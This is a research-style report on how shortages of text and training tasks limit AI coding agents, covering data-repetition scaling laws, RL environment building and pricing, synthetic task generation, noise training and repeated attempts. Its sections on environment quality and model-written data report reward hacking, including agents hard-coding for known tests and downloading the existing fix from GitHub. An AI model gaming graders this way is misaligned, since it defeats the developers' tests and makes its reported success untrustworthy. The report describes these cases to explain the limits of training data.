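A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this yields in 2023, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain their formula:

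effective data = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. The effective data never exceeds U times (1 + R*), however many passes a developer makes. Villalobos and colleagues took this ceiling to be between 3 and 15 times the original data. If it is 15 times, four passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, and 16 passes are worth about 10 times as much. Four passes over The Stack v3 would then be worth roughly 18 trillion tokens of new text.

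The formula can't account for harm from repetition. A model trained on the same text too many times memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for as many as 16 passes over the data. They found that each extra pass did more harm than the last, and that the harm was greatest for large models trained on small datasets. They correct the formula by adding a penalty to the predicted error. In its simplest form, the penalty is P · R · N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant.

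Developers with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget would train a model of 700 million parameters for 10 passes over the data if they used a formula that ignores overfitting. Using Lovelace and colleagues' formula, they would train a model of 2.2 billion parameters for 3 passes. The researchers trained both models, and the larger one was clearly better at predicting unseen text.

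Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a developer could train a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They expect this situation to become common, because web text grows by about 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. With 200 million tokens, standard training overfitted whether they added parameters or passes over the text. They largely fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, to as much as 30 times its usual level. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, and they estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model that they trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

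It is unclear how much of this holds for models of commercial size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula in which the most that repetition can add falls as models grow. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter, their fit implies that endless repetition adds at most the equivalent of about four times the original data. For 70 billion parameters, it adds at most a little over half the original data. The second figure is a guess, because it extends the fit to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained. Training on machine-paraphrased text works for small models, but they expect it to be ineffective from about 7 billion parameters upwards.

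Other methods save less data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens during training so that the model would rely less on memorised context. They estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, and it also helped slightly on code. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that as data gets more expensive, developers should buy less of it and make more passes over it.

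These results suggest that a shortage of text or code alone would be manageable, at least for a while. But the experiments mostly measured how well small models predict more text of the same kind, so they address the quantity of data rather than its coverage.

### Inside a training environment

Reinforcement learning needs tasks rather than text, and no ready-made internet of tasks exists. Suppose a developer wants to build one from a fault that engineers once fixed in the billing system. The environment would need:

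- a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix;
- the right versions of the language, libraries and database, usually in a container, a sealed package that can run in thousands of copies;
- a task statement, such as "customers who change plan in the middle of a month pay twice";
- hidden tests, some of which fail until the agent fixes the fault, while others pass beforehand and must still pass afterwards.

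Public projects supply the raw material cheaply, but most changes lack one of these parts. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that got 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 pull requests, a yield of less than 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

The tests matter most because they determine what the model learns. If they check only three customers' invoices and the agent finds out which three, it can write code that handles those customers without fixing the fault. That code gets a perfect score, so training makes the model more likely to use the same trick again. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and found that this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, was the interviewees' most consistent worry about quality. One researcher described models looking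 up the solution or opening later versions of the repository, which contain the fix. Founders said that closing such gaps takes many rounds of checking.

Even when a model doesn't cheat, a weak grader may reject a good repair because the tests require a particular function name, or give full marks to working code that nobody will be able to maintain. Grader quality is therefore part of data quality, and ten thousand tasks with careless tests could be less useful than one thousand with careful ones.

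A task's difficulty must also suit the model being trained. Common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if it is 0.1%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so developers have to keep finding harder tasks as models improve.

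### The market for environments

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 startups that sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data-labelling companies such as Surge and Mercor also sell them, AI developers build some themselves, and software companies may help make environments for their own products. Buyers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning, but they also save successful attempts as demonstrations for a model to imitate, which is easier for developers who can't yet run reinforcement learning on a large scale.

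Most of the following prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
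| Contract with an AI developer | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Investors have continued to fund this work. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to train AI agents, and its backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Investors evidently expect demand to move from isolated coding problems to whole jobs.

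Sellers find it hard to grow without lowering quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that contractors need motivating, and that someone has to check they aren't passing off a language model's work as their own. A founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard was limiting revenue. Quality is also a problem with replicas. One researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let an AI model write it without much checking.

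### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

Mechanize believes that the scarce input is what experienced engineers know but have never written down. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who has to keep systems running when parts fail, protect them from attack and foresee where they will slow down. Simple tests capture little of this. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that environments for such work need full-time specialists who spend months on them, not short-term contractors.

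Mechanize sells environments, and the essay ends with a job advertisement, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still plausible for work that depends on local knowledge as much as fixing the billing fault does. But a founder in the same business told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. If so, the bottleneck is supervision more than expertise, and companies might get better at supervising with practice.

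Mechanize's other argument is about cost. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power for each thing the model learns. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains, pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may take thousands or even millions of tokens to produce one verdict. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put a price on this. They assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, that a token costs what xAI charged for Grok 4 ($15 per million), and that the model makes 64 attempts at each task:

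500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If a developer reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that nobody should spend that much on computing for a $100 task, and they predicted in August 2025 that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain report a range of $200 to $2,000, which is mostly below that prediction, but they probably conducted their interviews before the year was up.

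### Greenblatt's reply

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputes the view that progress will jump once AI companies get good training tasks. Some people drew this conclusion from the poor state of environments, reasoning that companies had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning but wasted much of it on bad tasks.

Greenblatt agrees that environments matter and will improve, but he argues that they were already improving and that this probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and the trend would slow without new ones. If companies suddenly put more effort into environments, they would have to take it from other work that was probably almost as useful.

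He is similarly doubtful that AI models will soon build their own environments and set off a rapid acceleration. He expects models to help people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones alone, so the effect would arrive gradually. He thinks a breakthrough is possible, but that AI has had perhaps two in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend.

This argument is about what to expect by default, and it assumes that companies spend their effort sensibly. One commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* doubted that they could, because they have too few people and too few chances to test ideas. A company in that position could overlook a large improvement for some time. The time horizon has also been doubling about twice as fast lately as it was in METR's 2025 paper. Better environments may have contributed to this speedup, as may more computing power or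 better algorithms.

Greenblatt also estimated that an AI company could plausibly spend a billion dollars on environments, enough to buy a million at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He estimated that training on one hard software task would take $10 to $1,000 of computing, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each, and thought it reasonable to spend roughly as much on building the task. In the comments, he said that Mechanize had probably overstated what developers would soon spend on an average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He pointed out that many training tasks are small and that public token prices can easily be three times what the computing costs the company.

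The disagreement affects which tasks are worth buying. Take a cheap task at $200 and a careful one at $2,000, the two ends of the usual price range. Suppose that half of the cheap tasks turn out to be usable and nine in ten of the careful ones. (These shares are invented.) The developer finds out only after training, so it pays for computing on the bad tasks too. The cost per usable task is then:

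| Computing cost per task | Cheap tasks | Careful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 (Mechanize's estimate) | $5,200 | $4,889 |
| $100 (within Greenblatt's range) | $600 | $2,333 |

At Mechanize's figure for computing per task, careful tasks are slightly cheaper overall than cheap ones. At $100, they cost almost four times as much, and the two break even at about $2,050. The calculation leaves out the harm from bad tasks that teach a model to cheat, and including it would favour careful tasks. It also treats all usable tasks as equally valuable, although a careful one may teach a model something that no number of cheap ones would.

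### What prices can show about scarcity

Developers spend much less on environments than on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. These are different companies, but the gap is wide. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, about 20 times the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to keep developers short of ordinary software tasks.

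A small budget for environments can reflect a shortage of good ones. Greenblatt expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning, because they know how to buy more chips quickly but can't increase the supply of good environments as fast. The founder whose company could sell more tasks than it can make describes the same problem. If data and computing power each need the other, as Mechanize argues, a shortage of good tasks could limit what a much larger computing budget achieves.

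The prices also don't suggest that sellers can charge whatever they like. At $100 an hour, roughly Greenblatt's figure for a decent software engineer, $2,000 pays for 20 hours of work, which is a plausible amount of time to spend making a good task. The premium for exclusive rights looks more like a sign of scarcity, but it may also compensate sellers for losing the chance to sell the same task to four or five developers.

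Prices are also a poor guide to whether data or messiness is the limit. A task may be expensive because few people have the knowledge to write it, or because the work is so vague that a reliable grader takes weeks to build. The price could be the same in both cases. Only tasks that somebody has turned into an environment have a market price, so prices leave out any work that nobody can write a test for.

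Kourabi and Patel believe demand for coding environments is high enough for buyers to acquire failed startups just for their private code. Such a purchase could supply a real billing system, with its unwritten conventions and perhaps years of bug reports. But the buyer would still have to write the hidden tests, probably without help from the people who used the system.

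## Experiments that add or change training tasks

Training experiments come closer than prices to showing whether more tasks would make agents better at messy work, because researchers can keep the model the same, change its training tasks and measure how its scores change. Most of these experiments use open models, which anyone can retrain, and tasks generated by software.

### How to make tasks automatically

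The most direct method is to search pull requests for fixes that turn a failing test into a passing one. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 146,568 pull requests. They could install the code for 23,389 of them, and 10,169 of those met the test requirement, or 7% of the original total.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, used AI agents to write the installation files and test scripts. They built 45,320 environments for $891,000, or about $20 each. They then spent $576,000 having models attempt the tasks and removing the trivial or impossible ones, which left about 9,000. Each usable task therefore cost roughly $163 in total, slightly less than the cheapest tasks that startups sell.

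Planting bugs is far cheaper. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) set up each working repository once and then broke it in many ways. A language model rewrote a function badly, a script deleted a condition or swapped an operator, or a model brought back an old bug by undoing a pull request. *SWE-smith* kept a bug only if it made a passing test fail, and a model then wrote an issue report. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories and took one researcher about 20 hours. It cost $1,360, which included issue reports for only 10,000 of the bugs.

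A planted bug is usually small, with a median of five changed lines. For longer work, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a system that turns a finished project into a written specification and asks the agent to build the whole project from scratch. The project's own tests, about 200 on average, grade the result. It is the same kind of job as the port at the start of this report. An AI agent then revises each task for up to 12 rounds to raise a score:

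Q = A · C · S

A is 1 if the original code passes every test and an empty workspace scores zero, and 0 otherwise. C measures how much the project's functions depend on one another, and S grows with the amount of code and the number of outside libraries. Computing Q doesn't require a model to attempt the task, which would be slow and expensive for projects of this size. The revisions also fix faulty tasks. In a trial with 500 repositories, up to three rounds of repair raised the number of usable environments from 169 to 347.

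Tasks can also be adjusted to the learner's level. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned question-and-answer posts, data notebooks and command examples into command-line tasks, then had the learner try them. If the learner solved a task more than half the time, an AI agent made it harder. If the learner never solved it but passed some of the tests, the agent made it easier. For tasks in between, the agent changed the setting, for example by swapping one machine-learning library for another. This was meant to avoid tasks on which every attempt gets the same score. Making tasks easier worked fairly well, raising the learner's median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. Making them harder was less reliable and had the intended effect on only 60% of those tasks.

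All of these methods start from something that already works, such as a merged fix, a tested repository or an accepted answer, so they can't start from, for example, a billing system when nobody knows what the correct invoices are.

### What more tasks do to scores

Researchers had published scaling curves for this kind of data by the end of 2024, and two larger experiments followed in 2025. Yang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts at the tasks. Yang and colleagues used 5,016 attempts at fixing planted bugs, and Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Zeng and colleagues used 8,209 attempts at tasks from real pull requests, and the score reached 38.0%. Both groups found that scores rose as they added data, and Zeng and colleagues saw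 no sign that the gains were levelling off. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports a similar pattern and finds that larger models gain more from each addition.

"No saturation" can mislead, because these curves tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, so each extra thousand tasks adds less than the thousand before. Yang and colleagues got 28.2% from 500 trajectories, 12 points below their result with ten times as many. This 12-point gap overstates the effect of quantity, because the smaller set also came from weaker teachers.

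The failure model from earlier in this report can be used to estimate roughly how a 12-point gain would change the time horizon. If all the test tasks were equally long, the horizon would become about 1.4 times as long with a constant risk of failure, or about 1.7 times as long with the falling risk that Hamilton estimated. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the best models' horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Imitating ten times as many tidy bug fixes each year would less than double them, so the leading developers must be getting most of their progress from something else.

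Later experiments scored much higher. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 trajectories and got 62.4% with 32 billion parameters and 66.0% with 72 billion. They also report that scores rose logarithmically with the number of trajectories, without levelling off. At 12 points per tenfold increase in trajectories, going from 5,016 to 13,000 should add only about 5 points, but the gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models is 22 points. Better teachers, different agent software and more careful selection probably account for much of the rest.

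The evidence is less clear on which tasks to select. Fu and colleagues found that keeping tasks of suitable difficulty helped beyond the effect of quantity. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on each of four sets of 500 trajectories. From the easiest set to the hardest, the scores were 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. But Yang and colleagues rated difficulty with a model that had learned from human judgements, while Fu and colleagues had models attempt the tasks.

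Alibaba's Qwen team has the largest collection. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes about 800,000 verifiable tasks in nine programming languages, made by planting bugs in repositories from existing datasets, plus a further set from recent pull requests. The model, which has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, scores about 71% on SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose steadily with the number of training tokens, but the team did not plot it against the number of tasks. Trajectories recorded in one agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, also helped much less in another.

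Shen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on 560 of their 4,567 command-line environments. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 3.1% to 10.7%. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 40% to 43%, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points, so it may hardly have improved. They tried only one quantity of data, so they did not measure how scores change as data increases.

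Scores rose most steeply with added training environments in the RepoFactory experiment. On NL2Repo-Bench, where an agent builds a complete repository from a description, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 23.8% without the new environments, 36.5% after training on 3,000 of them and 46.4% after training on 5,577. The gain was nearly constant, at 4.2 points per thousand environments up to 3,000 and 3.8 after that, although *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes the gains as more pronounced beyond 3,000. The teacher model, Qwen3.8-Max, scores 55.9% on the same test, so imitation alone will probably stop helping at around that score.

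| Experiment | Base model | Training data | Test | Score before and after | Does the curve flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 trajectories from planted bugs | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% → 40.2% | Still rising |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8,209 trajectories from pull requests | SWE-bench Verified | 38.0% after | Not by 8,209 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | about 13,000 trajectories from pull requests | SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% after | Logarithmic, still rising |
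| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Qwen3-Next | about 800,000 tasks, among much other data | SWE-bench Verified | about 71% after | Rises with tokens; no curve for tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 560 environments | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.1% → 10.7% | One quantity only |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5,577 environments | NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% → 46.4% | Nearly straight so far |

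### More tasks or more kinds of task

Adding tasks usually adds variety too, so when scores rise, it's unclear whether the model needed more of the same data or wider coverage. Yang and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of trajectories at 700 and drawing them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect outside software engineering. Their Agent World Model generates simulated services, such as a shop or a bank, each with a database, a set of tools and ten tasks that the agent must complete by using the tools rather than writing code. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 and 526 of these environments. Training on 10 made the model much worse, training on 100 improved it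 substantially, and training on 526 improved it further, so the gains had not levelled off.

The training runs probably differed much less in the amount of practice than in its variety. A full run drew about 6,100 tasks, counting repeats. Ten environments contain at most 100 different tasks, so the model would have trained on each one about 61 times or more and could have memorised the answers. The 526 environments supplied 3,315 tasks, so it would have trained on each one about twice. Because the number of tasks rose with the number of environments, the experiment doesn't establish whether 3,315 tasks in just ten environments would have worked as well.

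Variety also helped much less with difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues took a test of how well models call software functions and grouped its tasks by the number of calls each one needs. A model with 8 billion parameters gained 26.7 points on the simplest group and 1.1 on the hardest.

RepoFactory reports the clearest comparison for software. The same model was trained separately on 11,000 trajectories from each of six older datasets, which all contain repairs or other changes to existing code, with the same teacher throughout. On NL2Repo-Bench, none of the six changed the score by more than 1.4 points, while a similar number of RepoFactory trajectories added 22.6 points. The older datasets evidently didn't teach the model to build a whole project, which suggests a gap in coverage that more bug-fixing data would not fill.

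Five of the six datasets lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, the test they most resemble. One of the five, Scale-SWE, had raised an earlier Qwen model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%, according to *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026). It lowered the newer model's score from 65.8% to 56.2%. The newer model had probably already learned most of what these tasks could teach, so whether a dataset helps depends on the model as well as the data. However, RepoFactory's makers had an interest in the result, and other training settings might have suited the older datasets better.

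Coverage can also mean knowledge of one particular codebase. Yang and colleagues planted bugs in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and further trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 700 trajectories from it. The model's success rate on 22 real SymPy issues rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, a gain of about two issues, with only a small loss elsewhere. A company could do the same with its billing system. The agent might learn how the code is organized and any conventions that the tests enforce, but it would not learn what a correct invoice looks like in cases that no test covers.

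### When models learn from other models

Models produced nearly all the trajectories in these experiments and many of the tasks. Training on model output can be harmful. In 2023 researchers coined the term "model collapse" after training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare patterns disappeared, errors built up, and the later models produced narrower and worse output.

Rare patterns can get lost when a model learns from another model's output. Suppose one function in a thousand handles an unusual database error, and a model writes such functions with exactly that probability. If it writes 1,000 functions to train the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them handles that error. The next model then has no example of it and can't pass it on. In later experiments, keeping the original human data in the mix largely prevented collapse.

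Code has two advantages when a model is trained on a teacher model's solutions. The repositories are mostly human work, so each new task includes some material that the teacher did not write. A program can also run the tests and discard failed solutions before training. In *SWE-smith*, the teacher solved the tasks in only 36% of attempts, and the researchers discarded the rest. Without tests, they would have had to train on many wrong fixes or find another way to recognise them.

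But tests can't restore variety to the training data. A thousand correct solutions may all follow the same routine, and any task the teacher never solves drops out. When Yang and colleagues replaced model-written issue reports with a fixed template, the teacher's trajectories contained 31% fewer distinct actions. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* warns that relying heavily on synthetic data can improve performance on targeted tasks while making a model less adaptable and its answers less diverse. The Qwen team therefore used as little synthetic data as it could in the stage before fine-tuning.

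Results conflict on whether real tasks are better for training than synthetic ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* describes a comparison in which *SWE-smith*'s planted bugs trained a slightly worse model than SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks. Yang and colleagues had found planted bugs about 8 points better with 500 trajectories, but their agent software differed from the software SWE-Gym's makers used.

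Tests also let some bad tasks and bad solutions through. In one example from Fu and colleagues, an issue requires checking a full commit hash, the long code that identifies a version of a repository, but a solution that checks only the first seven characters passes. Shen and colleagues found 94 tasks, about 2% of the total, whose tests required something that wasn't in the instructions. The same AI agent had written the tests and the reference solution, so both relied on the same unstated assumption and the automatic checks passed. The researchers looked for such flaws only in tasks that every attempt had failed, so they would have missed tests that were too lenient.

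Capable agents also look for existing fixes to copy. The Qwen team removed the fix from each repository's history, but during reinforcement learning its agents learned to reconnect to GitHub and download it. Tests couldn't catch this because a copied fix passes all of them, so the team had to block commands that combined a link to the repository with a download tool.

Tests offer even less protection against bad training data when the job is messy. If nobody can write a test for the billing fault, there is no automatic way to separate good AI-written repairs from bad ones before the next model is trained on them.

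### Training in deliberately imperfect settings

Making a training task tidier can teach an agent bad habits. Yang and colleagues put one of the failing tests into the issue report. The teacher model solved more tasks with this help, but the model trained on its solutions did no better. That model had also learned to often skip reproducing the bug, a step that work like the billing fault depends on. On new issues without such a test, it tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 runs, compared with 379 for a model trained on ordinary reports.

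Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, took the opposite approach and made tidy tasks messier. Their agents handled simulated customer service, deliveries and travel bookings, not software work. The same language model played the customer and added two kinds of trouble. Customers became vague, changed their minds or gave irrelevant details. Tools failed, returned only part of an answer, returned something false or buried the answer in unnecessary text. The underlying goal stayed the same, so the grader could still check whether the agent had achieved it.

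The agent made 64 attempts at each task. Training began without noise, and the researchers added noise in stages, whenever success rates on noisy and clean attempts were within 5 percentage points of each other. At most half the attempts were noisy. The algorithm compared noisy attempts only with other noisy ones, so the agent wasn't penalised for having a difficult customer.

They tested the agents with and without noise in six areas, such as retail and airline service. These are the average success rates:

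| Model and training | Without noise | With noise | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, training with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, training with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

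Clean training raised scores with and without noise by about the same proportion, so the share lost to noise barely changed, similar to the fixed penalty described earlier. Training with noise reduced the percentage-point loss by 38% for the smaller model and 35% for the larger one. It also slightly improved results without noise.

For the smaller model, noise training removed most of the loss on deliveries but almost none on in-store services. The share of noisy attempts also mattered. When Chen and colleagues made every attempt noisy, success on noisy deliveries was 13.3%, compared with 21.5% for the full method, 16.0% for clean training and 11.8% for no training. Training an agent only on noisy attempts from the start may therefore teach it less than clean training does.

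This experiment is close to the first test proposed at the start of the report, in which two copies of a model train on different data and are then tested on the same messy tasks. A little over a third of the gap came from a lack of suitable training. More or better noise training might close the rest, but some of it may remain because a tool that returns false information makes a task harder for anyone. Nobody measured how well people do under the same noise.

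The training noise also closely resembled the test noise. Several of the same researchers built the noisy benchmark, which, like the training, adds noise to both the customers and the tools. Agents might do worse with kinds of noise they had not seen in training.

If agents can learn to handle messiness from training, then part of the apparent limit from messiness is a lack of training data that covers it. The method should work for software. A developer could plant a bug in a billing program, keep the tests hidden, and replace the clear issue report with an annoyed customer's vague complaint. The agent could practise asking questions, doubting what people tell it, and continuing to search after looking in the wrong places. The grader would still work because the developer knows where the bug is.

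But that method depends on starting with a tidy task. It covers vague goals, unreliable tools and misleading reports, which make up much of everyday messiness, but not projects where nobody knows the right answer, where people disagree about what they want, or where a bad decision causes trouble only a year later. To make a training task from one of those projects, someone would have to solve the problem that makes the work messy.

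### Small models, familiar tests and short projects

Most of these experiments trained open models with between 4 billion and 80 billion parameters, often to imitate a much stronger model. The companies with the strongest models have no better model to imitate, so their models have to learn more from their own attempts. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the weak model more than tripled its score, while the strong model's score barely changed. This suggests that gains may shrink as models improve, but it could also mean that the 560 tasks were too easy for the stronger model.

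The tests usually resemble the training tasks. Most of the software experiments trained models on repairs to Python repositories and tested them on similar repairs. RepoFactory's model gained 22.6 points at building repositories, the task it was trained on, but between 1.3 and 6.8 points on four other tests. Some skills do transfer to less similar tasks. After command-line training, the small model of Shen and colleagues solved 6 of 15 difficult software-building tasks, up from 1, and Fu and colleagues saw gains of up to 12 points in mathematics. But these tests have definite answers, so they measure transfer only between tidy kinds of work.

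Little of this evidence concerns long projects. RepoFactory's tasks are among the longest, yet half of its original projects have no more than about 4,200 lines of code, and the median training trajectory has 64 turns. Its filters exclude any project that has 40,000 or more lines of Python, needs special hardware or can't run without an outside service. They would certainly exclude a real billing system for its connections to banks and tax software, and probably for its size too. None of these datasets contains a month-long project in which requirements change and early design choices cause problems later. Sixty-four attempts at one such project would take more than five years of simulated work, and each attempt would need its own customers, colleagues and changing demands.

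## Experiments that give models more computing time per task

An AI developer with no training tasks for some kind of work could leave the model unchanged and let it use more computing power on each task. If that worked as well as training on new data, a shortage of data would matter much less.

### How to use the extra computing power

The simplest method is to let the model work for longer, either by reasoning more before it acts or by taking more turns (a turn is one action and the response to it). *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that raising an agent's limit from 25 turns to 150 produced large gains and took its best model to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent that runs out of turns while still reading the code can't fix anything, so part of this gain probably came from giving agents enough turns to finish.

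A developer can also run the same job several times from the start and submit the best result. In mathematics, the developer can pick the most common answer, because correct attempts give the same number. This is harder with code, since two correct fixes rarely match line by line, so developers use tests or a model to choose the best attempt.

In step-by-step scoring, the agent proposes several possible next actions, a scoring model rates them, and the agent carries out only the most promising one. This can stop a bad idea before the agent spends an hour on it.

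Finally, several agents can divide the work, for example one writing code and another reviewing it. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes a test of this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 20,000 tokens per task, a writer and a reviewer solved every task in all three runs, but a single agent that revised its own code in response to feedback averaged about 98%. Longer reasoning alone and picking the best of several separate attempts both levelled off well below 100%. Feedback seems to have mattered much more than the number of agents. It also needed enough tokens, because with only 1,000 per task, separate attempts did best.

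### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model fixes a fault in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^8 ≈ 0.94

With eight attempts, a perfect selector would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 94%. A selector that is right 60% of the time would do much worse, and how much worse depends on what "right" means. If it finds a correct attempt in 60% of the batches that contain one, the success rate is 57%. If it instead judges each attempt separately and gets 60% of those judgements right, it approves 18% of all attempts correctly and 28% wrongly, because bad attempts are more common than good ones. Only 39% of the attempts it approves would then work.

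| Independent attempts | Perfect selector | Finds a correct attempt in 60% of batches that contain one | Judges each attempt with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 34% |
| 4 | 76% | 46% | 38% |
| 8 | 94% | 57% | 39% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 60% | 39% |

With the weakest selector, making more than four attempts brings almost no benefit. A METR note on measuring what agents can do (2026) cites a similar result from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). The share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose by four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic check, results from voting and learned graders stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

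Real attempts aren't independent either. They come from the same model, so if its training data didn't include the database setting that causes a fault, the eighth attempt will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, a 30% success rate could mean that the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, so eight attempts would do no better than one. According to figures that METR quotes, the accuracy of AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, rose from nearly zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to a little over 30% with a million. If the retries had been independent and every problem equally hard, a million of them would have solved practically everything.

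In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model solved 41.7% of a set of software tasks on its first try, but only 19.0% of the remaining tasks on its second, even with information about the first failure. After eleven tries it had solved 70.7% of the tasks. It would have solved 99.7% if every try had independently had the same chance of success as the first. A version that had not practised with information about its failures solved only 12.6% of the remaining tasks on its second try, so recovering from a failed attempt is partly a skill that needs its own training data.

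### Choosing among attempts at real bugs

In *R2E-Gym*, an early study of selection on real repositories, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. They then collected 26 attempts at each issue. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the issues, so even a perfect selector would have failed on more than a third of them.

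To choose among attempts, the researchers had a second model write new tests for each issue, and they discarded attempts that broke the project's existing tests. This raised the success rate to 43.7%. Choosing instead with a model trained to read the record of each attempt and estimate whether the fix was correct gave 42.8%. Combining the two methods raised the rate to 51.0%, which was a little over half of the possible gain.

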